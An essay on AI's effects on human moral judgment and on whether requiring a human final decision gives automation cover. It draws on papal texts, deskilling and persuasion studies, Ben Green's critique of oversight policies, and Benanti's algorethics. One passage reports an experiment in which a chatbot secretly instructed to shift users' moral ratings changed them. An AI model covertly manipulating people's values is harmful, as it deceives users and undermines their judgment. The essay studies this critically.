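In paragraph 140, Leo adds that every technology shapes the people who use it, so education should teach them to decide when, and for what purposes, they ought not to use AI. This decision requires prudence, and someone whose judgment had already weakened would struggle to make it. That may be why he puts the advice in a passage about education, since teachers can reach people before they become dependent.

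Paragraph 114 of the encyclical gives some reason for optimism. Leo writes that people learn to care for one another through simple acts, such as reading to a child or keeping an elderly person company, and that these acts train them to recognize others as persons. If he is right, the clerk gets much of her moral training outside the office, where the benefits software can't reduce it.

In February 2026, Pope Leo XIV urged priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI (Leo XIV, 2026, *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*). He said that muscles die if people don't use them and that the brain also needs exercise. Mares (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies*, reports that he was speaking in a closed-door question-and-answer session.

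His second reason, which he called the most important, was that a true homily shares the faith, which AI will never be able to do. He said parishioners want to see their priest's own experience of knowing and loving Christ.

The two reasons lead to different rules. If the worry is exercise, a priest who writes his own homily every Sunday could let AI draft one for a weekday Mass without much harm, but if the worry is witness, even that one homily is a failure. The muscle comparison is about intelligence in general, so it applies to moral judgment only when writing the homily requires some, as it would if the priest had to decide what to say on the Sunday after the local factory closed.

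### Evidence about skills

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark possible growths on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, comparing examinations done without AI before and after the doctors' clinics began using it routinely. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

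That is six fewer patients in every hundred, which would matter a great deal if AI caused it. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and other things may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged caution about blaming AI alone.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often each doctor found at least one growth of five millimetres or more. The rate was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards for experienced doctors, and 31.9 and 36.3 per cent for less experienced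 doctors. Neither change was statistically significant, but some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that Budzyń tested doctors who were still using AI on other patients, while their own study tested doctors who had stopped. The loss of skill might be real but reverse once doctors stop using AI. That would not help the benefits office, which has no plan to stop using its software.

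Experiments on reasoning show that AI help can quickly worsen later performance without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants a chatbot for 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. These participants solved 57 per cent of those three, while people who worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent.

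Part of that gap may have come from how the researchers excluded weak participants, so they repeated the experiment with a test of ability at the start. The gap shrank but did not disappear (71 against 77 per cent). The session took about 15 minutes, which is enough time to change how hard people try but hardly enough to destroy a skill.

Results seemed to depend on what people asked the chatbot for. Those who said they had mainly wanted answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had wanted hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI. Liu and colleagues caution that this comparison doesn't prove causation, since participants chose how to use the chatbot.

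Two other studies suggest the same. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an exploratory survey with short reasoning tasks, concludes that the effect of AI depends on how people use it.

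None of this shows that anyone lost a moral skill, since finding a growth in the bowel depends on looking carefully and fractions depend on calculation. Moral judgment might hold up better because people practise it all day at home and with colleagues. It might also decline for longer before anyone noticed, because no laboratory test can show whether a clerk has become less fair in the way that one can show whether a growth was precancerous.

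In principle, researchers could test this directly by giving one group of officials AI advice on hardship cases for six months, giving a second group none, and then having both groups judge new cases without AI. They could score whether each official noticed the facts that mattered and treated similar cases alike. They would first have to agree on which facts matter, and that is itself a moral judgment.

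### What moral advice does to people's answers

Researchers have tested an easier question, whether AI advice changes people's moral judgments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used a standard puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. The 1,269 participants read advice for or against pushing the stranger and then said what they thought was right. The table shows how many approved of pushing.

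| Who gave the advice | Reasons given? | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| "A moral advisor" | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| "A moral advisor" | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, while the reasons for it and the supposed adviser had almost none. Krügel and colleagues think people facing a dilemma are glad of any way out. They conclude that chatbots worsen this existing weakness by making advice so easy to get.

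Good advisers often change people's minds without weakening their judgment. But if instructions without reasons swayed these participants as much as arguments did, many of them were probably not weighing the arguments. They were also answering a strange puzzle in a five-minute online study with nobody's life at stake, and a clerk who has to face the claimant might think harder.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how wrong certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly. The participants then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings towards the middle of a nine-point scale. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0, and it was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued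 for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later.

People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time even without persuasion, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The cases that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot started near the middle on average, so they could show little of that drift, though Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule it out. The effect on how much punishment people wanted was weak and inconsistent. The experiment also shows what a chatbot can do when told to persuade, which is different from what happens when people rely on one meant to help.

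*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI, has a category closer to the virtue tradition's concern. The category includes cases in which AI gives a confident moral verdict that the user "adopts without critical engagement". The definition depends on how the user came to hold the view, so it doesn't cover someone who changes her mind after thinking the matter through.

### Confessors, rabbis, muftis and casebooks

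Religions have seldom asked people to judge alone. Aquinas considered docility, a readiness to learn from others, a part of prudence. He wrote that no one can consider every kind of case for himself, so people need advice from those who are older and more experienced. In his view, then, some reliance on advice helps people gain prudence rather than weakening their judgment.

Many traditions also limit how much of a person's judging an adviser may do. A Catholic examines his conscience before confession, so he has already done part of the judging when the priest speaks. Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits in the sixteenth century, told those who guide others through his *Spiritual Exercises* not to lean towards either side of a choice, but to stand like the pointer of a balance and let the person deal with God directly.

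In Islamic law, a mufti's fatwa is an opinion that doesn't bind the person who asked for it as a judge's ruling would. According to a well-known report, Muhammad told a follower to consult his own heart even when others had given him their opinions. A rabbi's answer to a practical question usually has more force. The Talmud discourages someone who has received a strict ruling from asking another sage in the hope of a lenient one. A chatbot user can secretly reword a question until he gets the answer he wants.

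Printed casebooks are closer to software. In the seventeenth century, Catholic confessors used manuals that sorted moral problems into types and gave a solution for each. Blaise Pascal mocked these manuals in his *Provincial Letters* because a reader could always find some respectable author to excuse him. The manuals resemble the templates that worry Vallor, but unlike a chatbot, they could not ask the reader questions.

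AI is available more often than any of these advisers. A man who sees his confessor once a month has to settle most of his quarrels himself, which gives him practice in moral judgment, but he could ask a chatbot about every quarrel.

A confessor can also be a role model. Vallor doubts that machines could be models of virtue, because they think and respond too differently from people. A young priest can watch an older one stay patient with a rude parishioner and learn how he does it. A chatbot may stay just as polite, but according to Leo it has no anger to control.

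Human advisers also learn by answering questions. If a congregation takes its questions to a chatbot, its rabbi gets less practice answering them, and after some years there may be nobody in the community who can tell when the chatbot is wrong. This applies Vallor's argument about supervisors to a synagogue, and it holds even if the chatbot doesn't harm the people who consult it.

Other differences are shrinking or favour AI. A system that keeps a record of past conversations may remember a person's history better than a busy priest does. Some spiritual directors have also encouraged dependence, and a few have abused it. A woman afraid to contradict her director might find it much easier to argue with a chatbot.

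### The case for artificial moral advisers

Philosophers who favour artificial moral advisers point out that people often judge badly without them. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a system that would take a person's own moral principles, gather the relevant facts and work out what those principles imply. Fatigue and friendship would not affect its advice. A clerk who believes in treating like cases alike might learn from it that she refuses more claims late in the afternoon, and so understand her own judgment better.

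Vallor allows for this kind of improvement, which she calls moral upskilling. She suggests that AI could give soldiers better information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or show them how far their habits match the standards of restraint they profess. ANU's *TWCF Project Description* outlines research on "moral automation", including whether it will reduce moral skill and how people could adapt AI to increase it.

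The defenders can also point to the claimants, who would suffer from any mistakes the adviser could have prevented. Aquinas's reply about counsel explains why a clerk should want to direct her own acts, but it gives the people she wrongly refuses no reason to accept that harm so that she can practice. Hospitals face the same conflict when they train surgeons. They usually let trainees operate under supervision, which protects the patient and still gives the trainee practice.

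An AI adviser could also ask questions instead of answering them. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a "Socratic assistant" that would press users for their reasons and point out gaps in them. The Vatican document *Antiqua et Nova* similarly distinguishes AI systems that help people develop critical thinking from the many that merely provide answers (paragraph 82).

The evidence for such a design is encouraging but comes from schoolwork. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which teenagers who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version designed to tutor them only partly reduced the harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* suggests software could encourage a first attempt, delay its help, offer partial hints or prompt the user to reflect.

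In the benefits office, the software might prompt the clerk to find out what was happening in the claimant's life during the month she missed the deadline. The clerk telephones, hears about the hospital and begins to wonder about such things. But if the software supplies the right question every time, the clerk may never learn to think of it herself. A developer would have to make the software prompt her less as she improves, as a good teacher does with a student. A manager in a hurry would probably prefer software that just gives the answer.

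Questions from software can also steer a person's judgment. If the software prompts a clerk for any reason to doubt a claimant's story, she will look for different facts than if it prompts her to consider what might have kept the claimant from replying. She might not notice this influence. Participants in the Hong Kong experiment found the chatbot with secret instructions no more convincing than the neutral one, but it still changed their answers.

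## Does demanding a human final decision give automation a cover?

A clerk who has lost the habit of judging claims can still sign refusal letters, and so can a clerk who has two minutes for each. Some critics think that requiring her signature can do more harm than requiring nothing. Applied to religious texts, their argument has five steps:

1. Religious texts ask that a human being make the final decision.
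2. An office can satisfy that wording by having an employee sign whatever the software produces.
3. Because of automation bias and workload, the employee's review does little to improve the results.
4. The signature makes the software look acceptable, and it moves blame from the people who chose the software to the employee.
5. The demand for a human final decision therefore helps the automation that religious writers meant to limit.

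The conclusion is stronger than the complaint that human review often fails, because it implies that requiring review can make things worse. That happens only if the requirement replaces a safeguard that would have worked, just as a smoke alarm without a battery does harm only if the family would otherwise have bought a working one.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green makes this argument about governments. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and documents about risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that people can't reliably provide any of these kinds of oversight, so the policies create a false sense of security.

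Religious statements fall into the same three groups. Pope Leo XIV's warning about decisions "fully delegated" to machines resembles a limit on solely automated decisions. The Vatican City decree, which leaves the power to decide with administrative staff, is a rule about discretion. Pope Francis asked for meaningful control in the Italian text of his G7 address.

### Would a signature satisfy the texts?

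A clerk's routine approval of automated decisions would satisfy some demands for a human final decision. The US bishops' step "Ensure Human Beings Are Responsible for Decision-Making" may require little more. An essay from Catholic Theological Ethics in the World Church, a network of moral theologians, argues that humans must stay in control, remain identifiable and take responsibility. Printing the clerk's name on each refusal would make someone identifiable, but the clerk's control may consist only of clicking to approve it.

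But Francis also warned of "de facto" delegation, and Leo objected to giving an algorithm "in practice" the power to judge who is worthy. Both objections still apply when a person signs off on a decision that the algorithm has effectively made.

Their objection has force only if somebody examines how decisions are made in practice. Green thought that organizations could easily evade the EU's limit on "solely" automated decisions by adding a token employee. In December 2023, however, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges looked past the lender's formal decision to what had determined the outcome. Applying Leo's phrase requires the same inquiry, but no Church court can compel a bank to disclose its records.

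Leo also asks for more than a signature. OSV News quotes his demand that, where algorithms influence credit, hiring or access to services, decisions be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight". The disabled woman whose benefit claim the office refused can't learn why from a signature. To meet Leo's demand, the office would have to give her its reasons and hear her answer, which might bring the missing hospital letter to light. But Green points out that many people don't know they can ask for a review after the event, or can't afford to. Even if the woman asks, she may fall behind on her rent before anyone replies.

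### How close religious writers come to the objection

Leo comes close in paragraph 109 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, on subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do. He wants communities to be able to make choices and corrections, not be confined to "mere oversight after the standards have been set elsewhere". The benefits clerk is in much the same position, since someone else chose the threshold and she only checks the results. The Holy See also concedes, in its working paper on weapons, that a person's judgment can weaken under formal oversight.

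In these passages, neither Leo nor the Holy See's diplomats add Green's claim that asking for oversight can make a bad system easier to adopt. Some Catholic comment even invites this problem. OSV News quotes a call for human oversight at "key decision points", with moral responsibility resting on "these agents", apparently the overseers. An office that took this advice literally would make the clerk responsible for a system she didn't choose.

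Religious writers may overlook this because they often have in mind people who can't reach a human at all. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Brian Patrick Green, 2025), a book by a research group of the Holy See's culture department, describes travellers stuck with an airline's chatbot who know that a person could quickly solve their problem. They are right only if the airline lets its staff change bookings.

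### Does the reviewer's judgment change anything?

The experiments with doctors and student pilots showed that reviewers often follow wrong advice. Ben Green adds that London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they really were.

Green also draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described the "ironies of automation" in 1983. An office buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green thinks catching the mistakes is harder than making the prediction oneself.

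The Kentucky study showed that judges don't fit this pattern. Green cites other studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. If judges decide unjustly, that is a reason to doubt that human review protects people, but it doesn't make their review a formality.

People can also review well. Green mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and accepts that it can help to ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the algorithm's. Green leaves open how much better design could improve review. It is therefore plausible that review does little good when a clerk has 240 cases a day, but that isn't true of everyone who has the final say.

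Green says that if officials often need to override software, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This advice makes sense when the software is inaccurate, but it doesn't address the popes' objection that software lacks mercy.

### How human review reassures courts and the public

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen his score from COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they exercised discretion, and required each score to come with a list of known concerns. It upheld Loomis's sentence, finding that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

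Green finds this reasoning circular. If scores may never change a sentence, using them is pointless, and if they may, they have the influence that worried the court. Green's argument goes a little too far, because a judge can give a score some weight without letting it determine the sentence. But the case is good evidence for Green's main point. The court doubted the software's accuracy and fairness, and it relied on the judge's discretion instead of deciding whether COMPAS was good enough to use at all.

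Government agencies offer similar reassurance. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics objected, the service called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" for staff to review. Allegheny County's human services department argued that its tool had few, if any, unintended bad effects because workers were willing to use their discretion.

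These examples show how a religious text could help to sell software, but they come from courts and public agencies, so they don't show that one ever has. A supplier could print the US bishops' phrase about human responsibility in a brochure, and the benefits office could truthfully say that it complied with it.

### Who takes the blame?

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) applies this image to failures of complex systems, where the nearest human operator takes the blame for something she barely controlled. This protects the technology instead of the person.

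One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no gauge that measured the cooling water directly, so they relied on readings from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running.

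These operators changed the outcome for the worse. A moral crumple zone can therefore form even when the human decision is real, if the person's share of the blame is larger than her share of the control.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the car and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, leaving her alone with a long, dull task that people do badly.

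Green describes a clearer case of this pattern, in which Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and said the software had not failed, although he admitted that it was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green agrees that the two officers should have investigated more carefully, but holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they put the software into use.

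The Vatican City decree risks the same result, since it makes one official solely responsible for an administrative procedure that uses AI.

Defenders of a human final decision can reply that victims need somebody to hold to account. Without a named person, the woman might face an office that blames the supplier and a supplier that blames the office. This is a good reason to name someone, but it answers the worry about scapegoats only if that person could have changed the system. Naming the manager who bought the software and set the quota in the refusal letter gives the manager a reason to fix them, whereas if the letter names the clerk, the office can dismiss her and carry on as before.

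In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers put people into automated systems for several purposes, such as correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting dignity and carrying liability, without making clear which they want. A clerk who is bad at catching errors might still be good at explaining a refusal to the person it affects. But if she only signs, carrying liability is the only one of these purposes she can serve.

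### What are the clerk and her employer guilty of?

Catholic moral theology distinguishes two ways of helping with a wrong that someone else directs. A helper who shares the wrongdoer's intention cooperates formally, which is always wrong. A helper who doesn't share it cooperates materially, which can be permissible if her act isn't wrong in itself and she has a serious enough reason. Theologians weigh how bad the harm is, how close her act is to it and how much it depends on her. They usually trace the distinction to Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian bishop.

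Suppose the clerk signs 240 decisions a day without reading the files, and one wrongly refuses the disabled woman's claim. The clerk doesn't want anyone to lose a benefit unjustly, so she isn't cooperating formally in that injustice. But she is much closer to it than the technician who keeps the office's computers running, because she refuses the claim by signing the decision. Theologians call such help immediate, and most think it wrong in serious matters even if the helper regrets the result.

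She may also do wrong herself. If the letter states that an official has considered the claim, she is asserting something she knows to be false. Aquinas calls it rash judgment when someone decides a doubtful matter on slight grounds, and her only ground is a recommendation she hasn't checked. If the software is right nine times in ten, that is some evidence, but it is evidence about the claims as a whole and very little about this claimant. When the software is right, the office has taken nothing from the claimant, but the statement that an official considered the claim is still false.

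Her guilt depends on what she knew and what she could do. According to the Catechism, fear, duress, habit and ignorance can reduce or even remove a person's responsibility. A clerk who would lose her job for reading the files is less guilty than one who has time to read them and doesn't bother. Ignorance is a weaker excuse if she could easily have learned the truth, perhaps by opening ten files at random.

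She might be right to stay in the job. She could read the refusals that look doubtful, tell her manager that the quota makes proper review impossible, and decline to certify that she has considered claims she hasn't read. If the office let her continue on those terms, she would probably do more good than a replacement who signed faster.

The employer is usually guiltier than the clerk. The Catechism holds people responsible for others' sins if they order or approve them, or fail to prevent them when they have a duty to. A manager who assigns 240 cases in an eight-hour day can work out that each gets two minutes, too little for anyone to judge it properly. If the manager wants the signatures so that the office will appear to review its claims, the manager intends to deceive people and the clerk is helping. If the manager never did the sum, the fault is negligence, and the manager can no longer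 plead ignorance once the clerk explains the problem.

Aquinas also considers who must repay the victim when several people were involved in taking something unjustly. He says the duty falls first on the person who gave the order, then on the person who carried it out. By analogy, the manager would have the first duty to see that the woman receives the money she missed.

On this account, the clerk's signature doesn't reduce her manager's guilt, because guilt isn't a fixed amount that one person can pass to another. The evangelical leaders who signed the 2019 statement could agree, since a God who judges everyone involved would not blame the clerk for the manager's part. Employers and courts sometimes do, and the signature makes that mistake easier.

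### Is company support for the Rome Call ethics washing?

Companies may gain from a signature too. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) uses "ethics-washing" for cases where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". Critics made this charge against the Rome Call for AI Ethics within days of Microsoft and IBM signing it in February 2020. The Call doesn't require a human final decision, but the worry is similar, since a respected name might make a product look acceptable when nobody has checked it.

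The Next Web's *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020) pointed out that the Call's sponsors encouraged new regulation but proposed no mechanism for it and restricted no risky technology. Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, argued in Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020) that companies need binding, detailed policies. A spokesperson for the Pontifical Academy for Life told Axios that the Call was a "first step toward awareness and engagement".

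*In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020) notes that Microsoft had recently won a Pentagon cloud-computing contract, and that some of the military work, such as targeted killing by drone, might conflict with the Vatican's principles. IBM's John Kelly said at the signing that his company did not sell its technology to just anyone, but neither company had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud. The Pentagon cancelled the Microsoft contract in 2021 for reasons unrelated to the Call.

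The academy's staff had seen the risk. In a Wall Street Journal report that Fox Business republished as *Pope Leo*, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia recalled his staff warning him that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted the Vatican's "stamp of approval", perhaps to help sales. Paglia met Smith anyway and decided that they both understood how important the issue was.

Francis defended the Call in his G7 address, published by the Holy See Press Office. He argued that people who can't agree on a single set of values can still find shared principles, and that these could win support from religions, international organizations and major corporations, which he called "key players" in AI. This explains why the Vatican wanted companies to sign, but not what the companies did differently afterwards.

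A better defence is that the Vatican never offered the Call as a replacement for law. In 2023 Francis asked for a binding international treaty on AI, which the Journal reported some technology executives want to avoid. Cardinal Giuseppe Versaldi told the newspaper it was not credible for the makers of these tools to regulate them. The critics of 2020 were also predicting the Call's effects, since it was only days old. The European Union adopted a binding AI law in 2024, so voluntary pledges did not prevent regulation there, though they may have influenced how strict it was.

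The suspicion returned in May 2026, when Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, joined the panel that presented *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported criticism that the Vatican was tacitly approving the company. In *Why is AI company Anthropic helping launch Pope Leo XIV's encyclical?*, Roewe (2026) reports that Ricky Manalo, a priest who has attended Catholic meetings with AI developers, warned against treating Olah's presence as a blessing on the company, which had not signed the Rome Call. Leo's encyclical sharply criticizes the concentration of power in technology companies, so it would be an odd way to promote one, but more people may have seen pictures of the event than read the text.

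### Can a weak rule lead to a stronger one?

Whether a demand for human decisions helps automation depends on what would happen without that demand. If the benefits office would otherwise have rejected the software, the demand gives the software cover. If the office would have bought the software anyway and sent out refusals nobody had signed, the demand adds a clerk who might save a few claimants from refusal or might make errors of her own.

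European law gives reason to hope that weak rules improve. Lawmakers first restricted solely automated decisions. Regulators then advised that a token gesture would not count as human involvement, and the SCHUFA ruling later extended the restriction to scores that lenders rely on heavily. But recognizing a loophole doesn't always lead to a stronger rule. Green reports that some regulators, including Canada's privacy commissioner, responded to the problem of rubber-stamping by dropping their calls to restrict solely automated decisions.

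The Vatican's wording has also become stronger. The Rome Call of 2020 contained no rule about who decides. Francis warned about de facto delegation in 2024, and Leo now wants decisions that people can understand and contest. The academy's description of the Call as a first step therefore seems fair for the Vatican, but it is less convincing for the companies, because signing the Call did not commit Microsoft or IBM to anything Leo wrote in 2026.

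Green would keep human oversight but require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A promise of human review would no longer be enough to make doubtful software acceptable.

Leo's encyclical gives Catholics reasons to support such a procedure. He argues in paragraph 104 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that a system's design can be at fault. If so, somebody should examine the design before an office starts using it. In paragraph 108 he wants communities to contribute to oversight. Vatican City's impact reports are a step in this direction, though the decree doesn't call for public approval of them.

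Under Green's procedure, the benefits office would have to test its reviewers with planted errors, at the speed it expected them to work, before using the software. The official who caught 6 of 24 errors and added 11 of her own would have failed. The office would then have to give her fewer cases or do without the software, and it could not use her signature to avoid that choice.

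## What is algorethics, and can it make a machine easier to overrule?

Ben Green would require an office to test its reviewers before using the software. Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan ethicist who advises the Vatican, wants developers to change the software too, so that reviewers can see when to doubt it. He calls his approach algorethics, a blend of "algorithm" and "ethics".

### Two meanings of one word

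In *Algor-Ethics*, a talk in Rome, Benanti (2018) called for a universal language that would make moral value understandable to a machine. His book *Oracoli*, published the same year, contrasted algorethics with "algocracy", or rule by algorithms.

Pope Francis adopted the word "algorethics" in November 2019, when he told a Vatican congress on children's online safety that engineers should help create this new ethics. In a February 2020 address to the Pontifical Academy for Life, he described algorethics as a bridge that could bring the principles of Catholic social teaching into digital technology.

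Since then, people have used the word both for the principles and for the work of building them into software. In *Algorethics*, a speech to religious leaders in Bali, Benanti (2022) listed the six principles of the Rome Call and called the whole approach algorethics. He has also used the word for "tables of values, principles and norms" that engineers would translate into the language of machines. Francis used both senses within two paragraphs of his G7 address (Holy See Press Office). He first called algorethics the "ethical moderation of algorithms", then said that the term condenses a series of shared principles.

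The difference matters because a company can sign the principles without changing any of its software, and an engineer can build in an ethical limit that nobody outside the company has agreed to.

*Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics*, from the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Lab, quotes Benanti's case for the second kind of algorethics. He argues that a machine that can refuse someone a loan or affect a trial must work with human values as well as execute code, so those values have to become "computable". He doesn't think this would make the machine moral. Heuer quotes him as saying that perceiving ethical value is "a purely human capacity", while machines work on numbers.

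### Putting doubt into the machine

Benanti's main design proposal is to "insinuate" a kind of uncertainty into the machine, as he told the Italian Catholic news agency SIR in the interview *Artificial intelligence. Paolo Benanti*. When in doubt, the machine would ask a person to validate its decision, and the two would look for the best solution together instead of the machine answering only yes or no.

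For the disabled woman's benefit claim, the software might display a question, such as whether the claimant was in hospital when the deadline passed. This would help with workload by showing the clerk where to spend her time, and it would reduce anchoring because she would have no verdict to stay close to. But much depends on what "validate" means. If the screen shows "Refuse this claim?" above a button marked "Confirm", phrasing the verdict as a question only adds a click for the clerk.

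*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a computer science paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, develops a similar idea mathematically. It shows that a machine unsure of what a person wants does at least as well by letting that person stop it as by acting on its own, provided the person judges rationally.

Suppose refusing the claim is worth +1 if the claim is unfounded and −3 if it is valid, and not refusing it is worth 0. The software estimates an 80 per cent chance that the claim is unfounded. Refusing at once is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 on average. Waiting for a clerk who always judges correctly is worth 0.8, because she stops the refusal whenever the claim is valid. If she approves every refusal, waiting is worth 0.2 minus the value of her time. Benanti's uncertainty therefore gives a machine a reason to ask a person only if that person actually checks the decision.

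### From the factory floor to the benefits office

Benanti's earlier proposals concerned factories where people and robots work side by side. In an interview with Bernardoni (2017), he said that these robots need four abilities. They should sense what people intend to do, act in ways people can understand, adapt to different personalities, and adjust their goals to suit the people around them. To make its actions understandable, for example, a robot should move its arm so that a worker can tell what it is reaching for, even if another path would use less energy.

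He called the ability to adjust goals "artificial humility". Elsewhere he gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that leaves some dust for later because the people in the room have other priorities.

He has since suggested that companies appoint an "Ethics Manager" to explain the values behind an AI system and help resolve conflicts between employees and the company (Harvard Business Review Italia, *Out of Balance*, 2019). *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Tews, 2025) reports that he has also asked whether people need a "cognitive right" to know when a machine tends to influence their behaviour.

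The table applies these ideas to the benefits office.

| Proposal | What the clerk would see | Cause of rubber-stamping it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling doubt | A question about the claim | Too many cases to read closely |
| Readable actions | The facts and the rule behind a recommendation | Advice she cannot check |
| Sensing intentions | The papers she probably wants next | The effort of checking |
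| Adapting to the person | More guidance if she is new to the job | Inexperience |
| Adjustable goals | No countdown while she telephones the claimant | Pressure to be quick |
| Outside certification | An error rate measured by an independent body | Reliance on the supplier's own account |
| A right to know about influence | A notice that the display may sway her | Anchoring |
| An ethics manager | Someone to call when she disagrees | The cost of disagreeing |

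Some of these measures could backfire. If the software detects that the clerk is leaning towards refusal, it may show the papers that support refusal and hide the reason to pay. The notice about influence would probably do little, because errors in AI advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial even after their training.

### One claim on four screens

At first, the clerk's screen shows only the word "Refuse" and a button to accept it. To disagree, she has to read the whole file without knowing where a mistake might be.

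A second version adds uncertainty: "About one in three recommendations like this one is wrong." In the earlier example of a reviewer with 240 claims, that was the error rate for the 48 doubtful cases, compared with one in 24 for the other 192. The clerk now has good reason to spend longer on this claim, but still doesn't know what to look for.

The third screen also lists missing information. It shows that the woman mentioned a hospital stay in March but the file contains no hospital letter, and that proof of admission before the 14th would change the recommendation. The clerk can now phone her or the hospital and get information the software didn't have.

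On the fourth screen, the clerk also sees the best reason to disagree, which is that the woman reported no working hours after February, as one would expect if she was ill. If the office requires a memo for every changed decision, the clerk can start the memo with this reason, so disagreeing takes less work.

The last screen would have been hard to build in 2018, but a current language model can write a plausible objection to almost any recommendation, including a correct one. The reviewer in the earlier example overturned about 5 per cent of the software's 216 sound decisions. If persuasive objections raised this to 10 per cent, she would introduce about 11 more errors and would have to catch 11 more of the software's 24 errors to make up for them.

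The display also can't reveal a gap that nothing in the file points to. If the woman never mentioned the hospital, the software may recommend refusal without showing any doubt, and the clerk may assume the recommendation is sound. The clerk would then make an error of omission, as the students in the flight simulator often did. Showing doubt on every screen wouldn't solve this, because clerks would soon learn to click past it.

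### Do people use the doubt they are shown?

Experiments support some of these additions more than others. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 308 people to answer questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

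The result for explanations fits what Xu found among lay people judging moles. The result for sources is harder to reconcile with the CORA experiment, where doctors often accepted a wrong answer if a cited passage seemed to support it. Perhaps sources help people who notice when a source doesn't support the answer and mislead those who don't notice.

A machine seems to be easier to overrule when it admits doubt in words. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, and most of these people had help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, with impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but". Some people followed wrong answers despite the warning.

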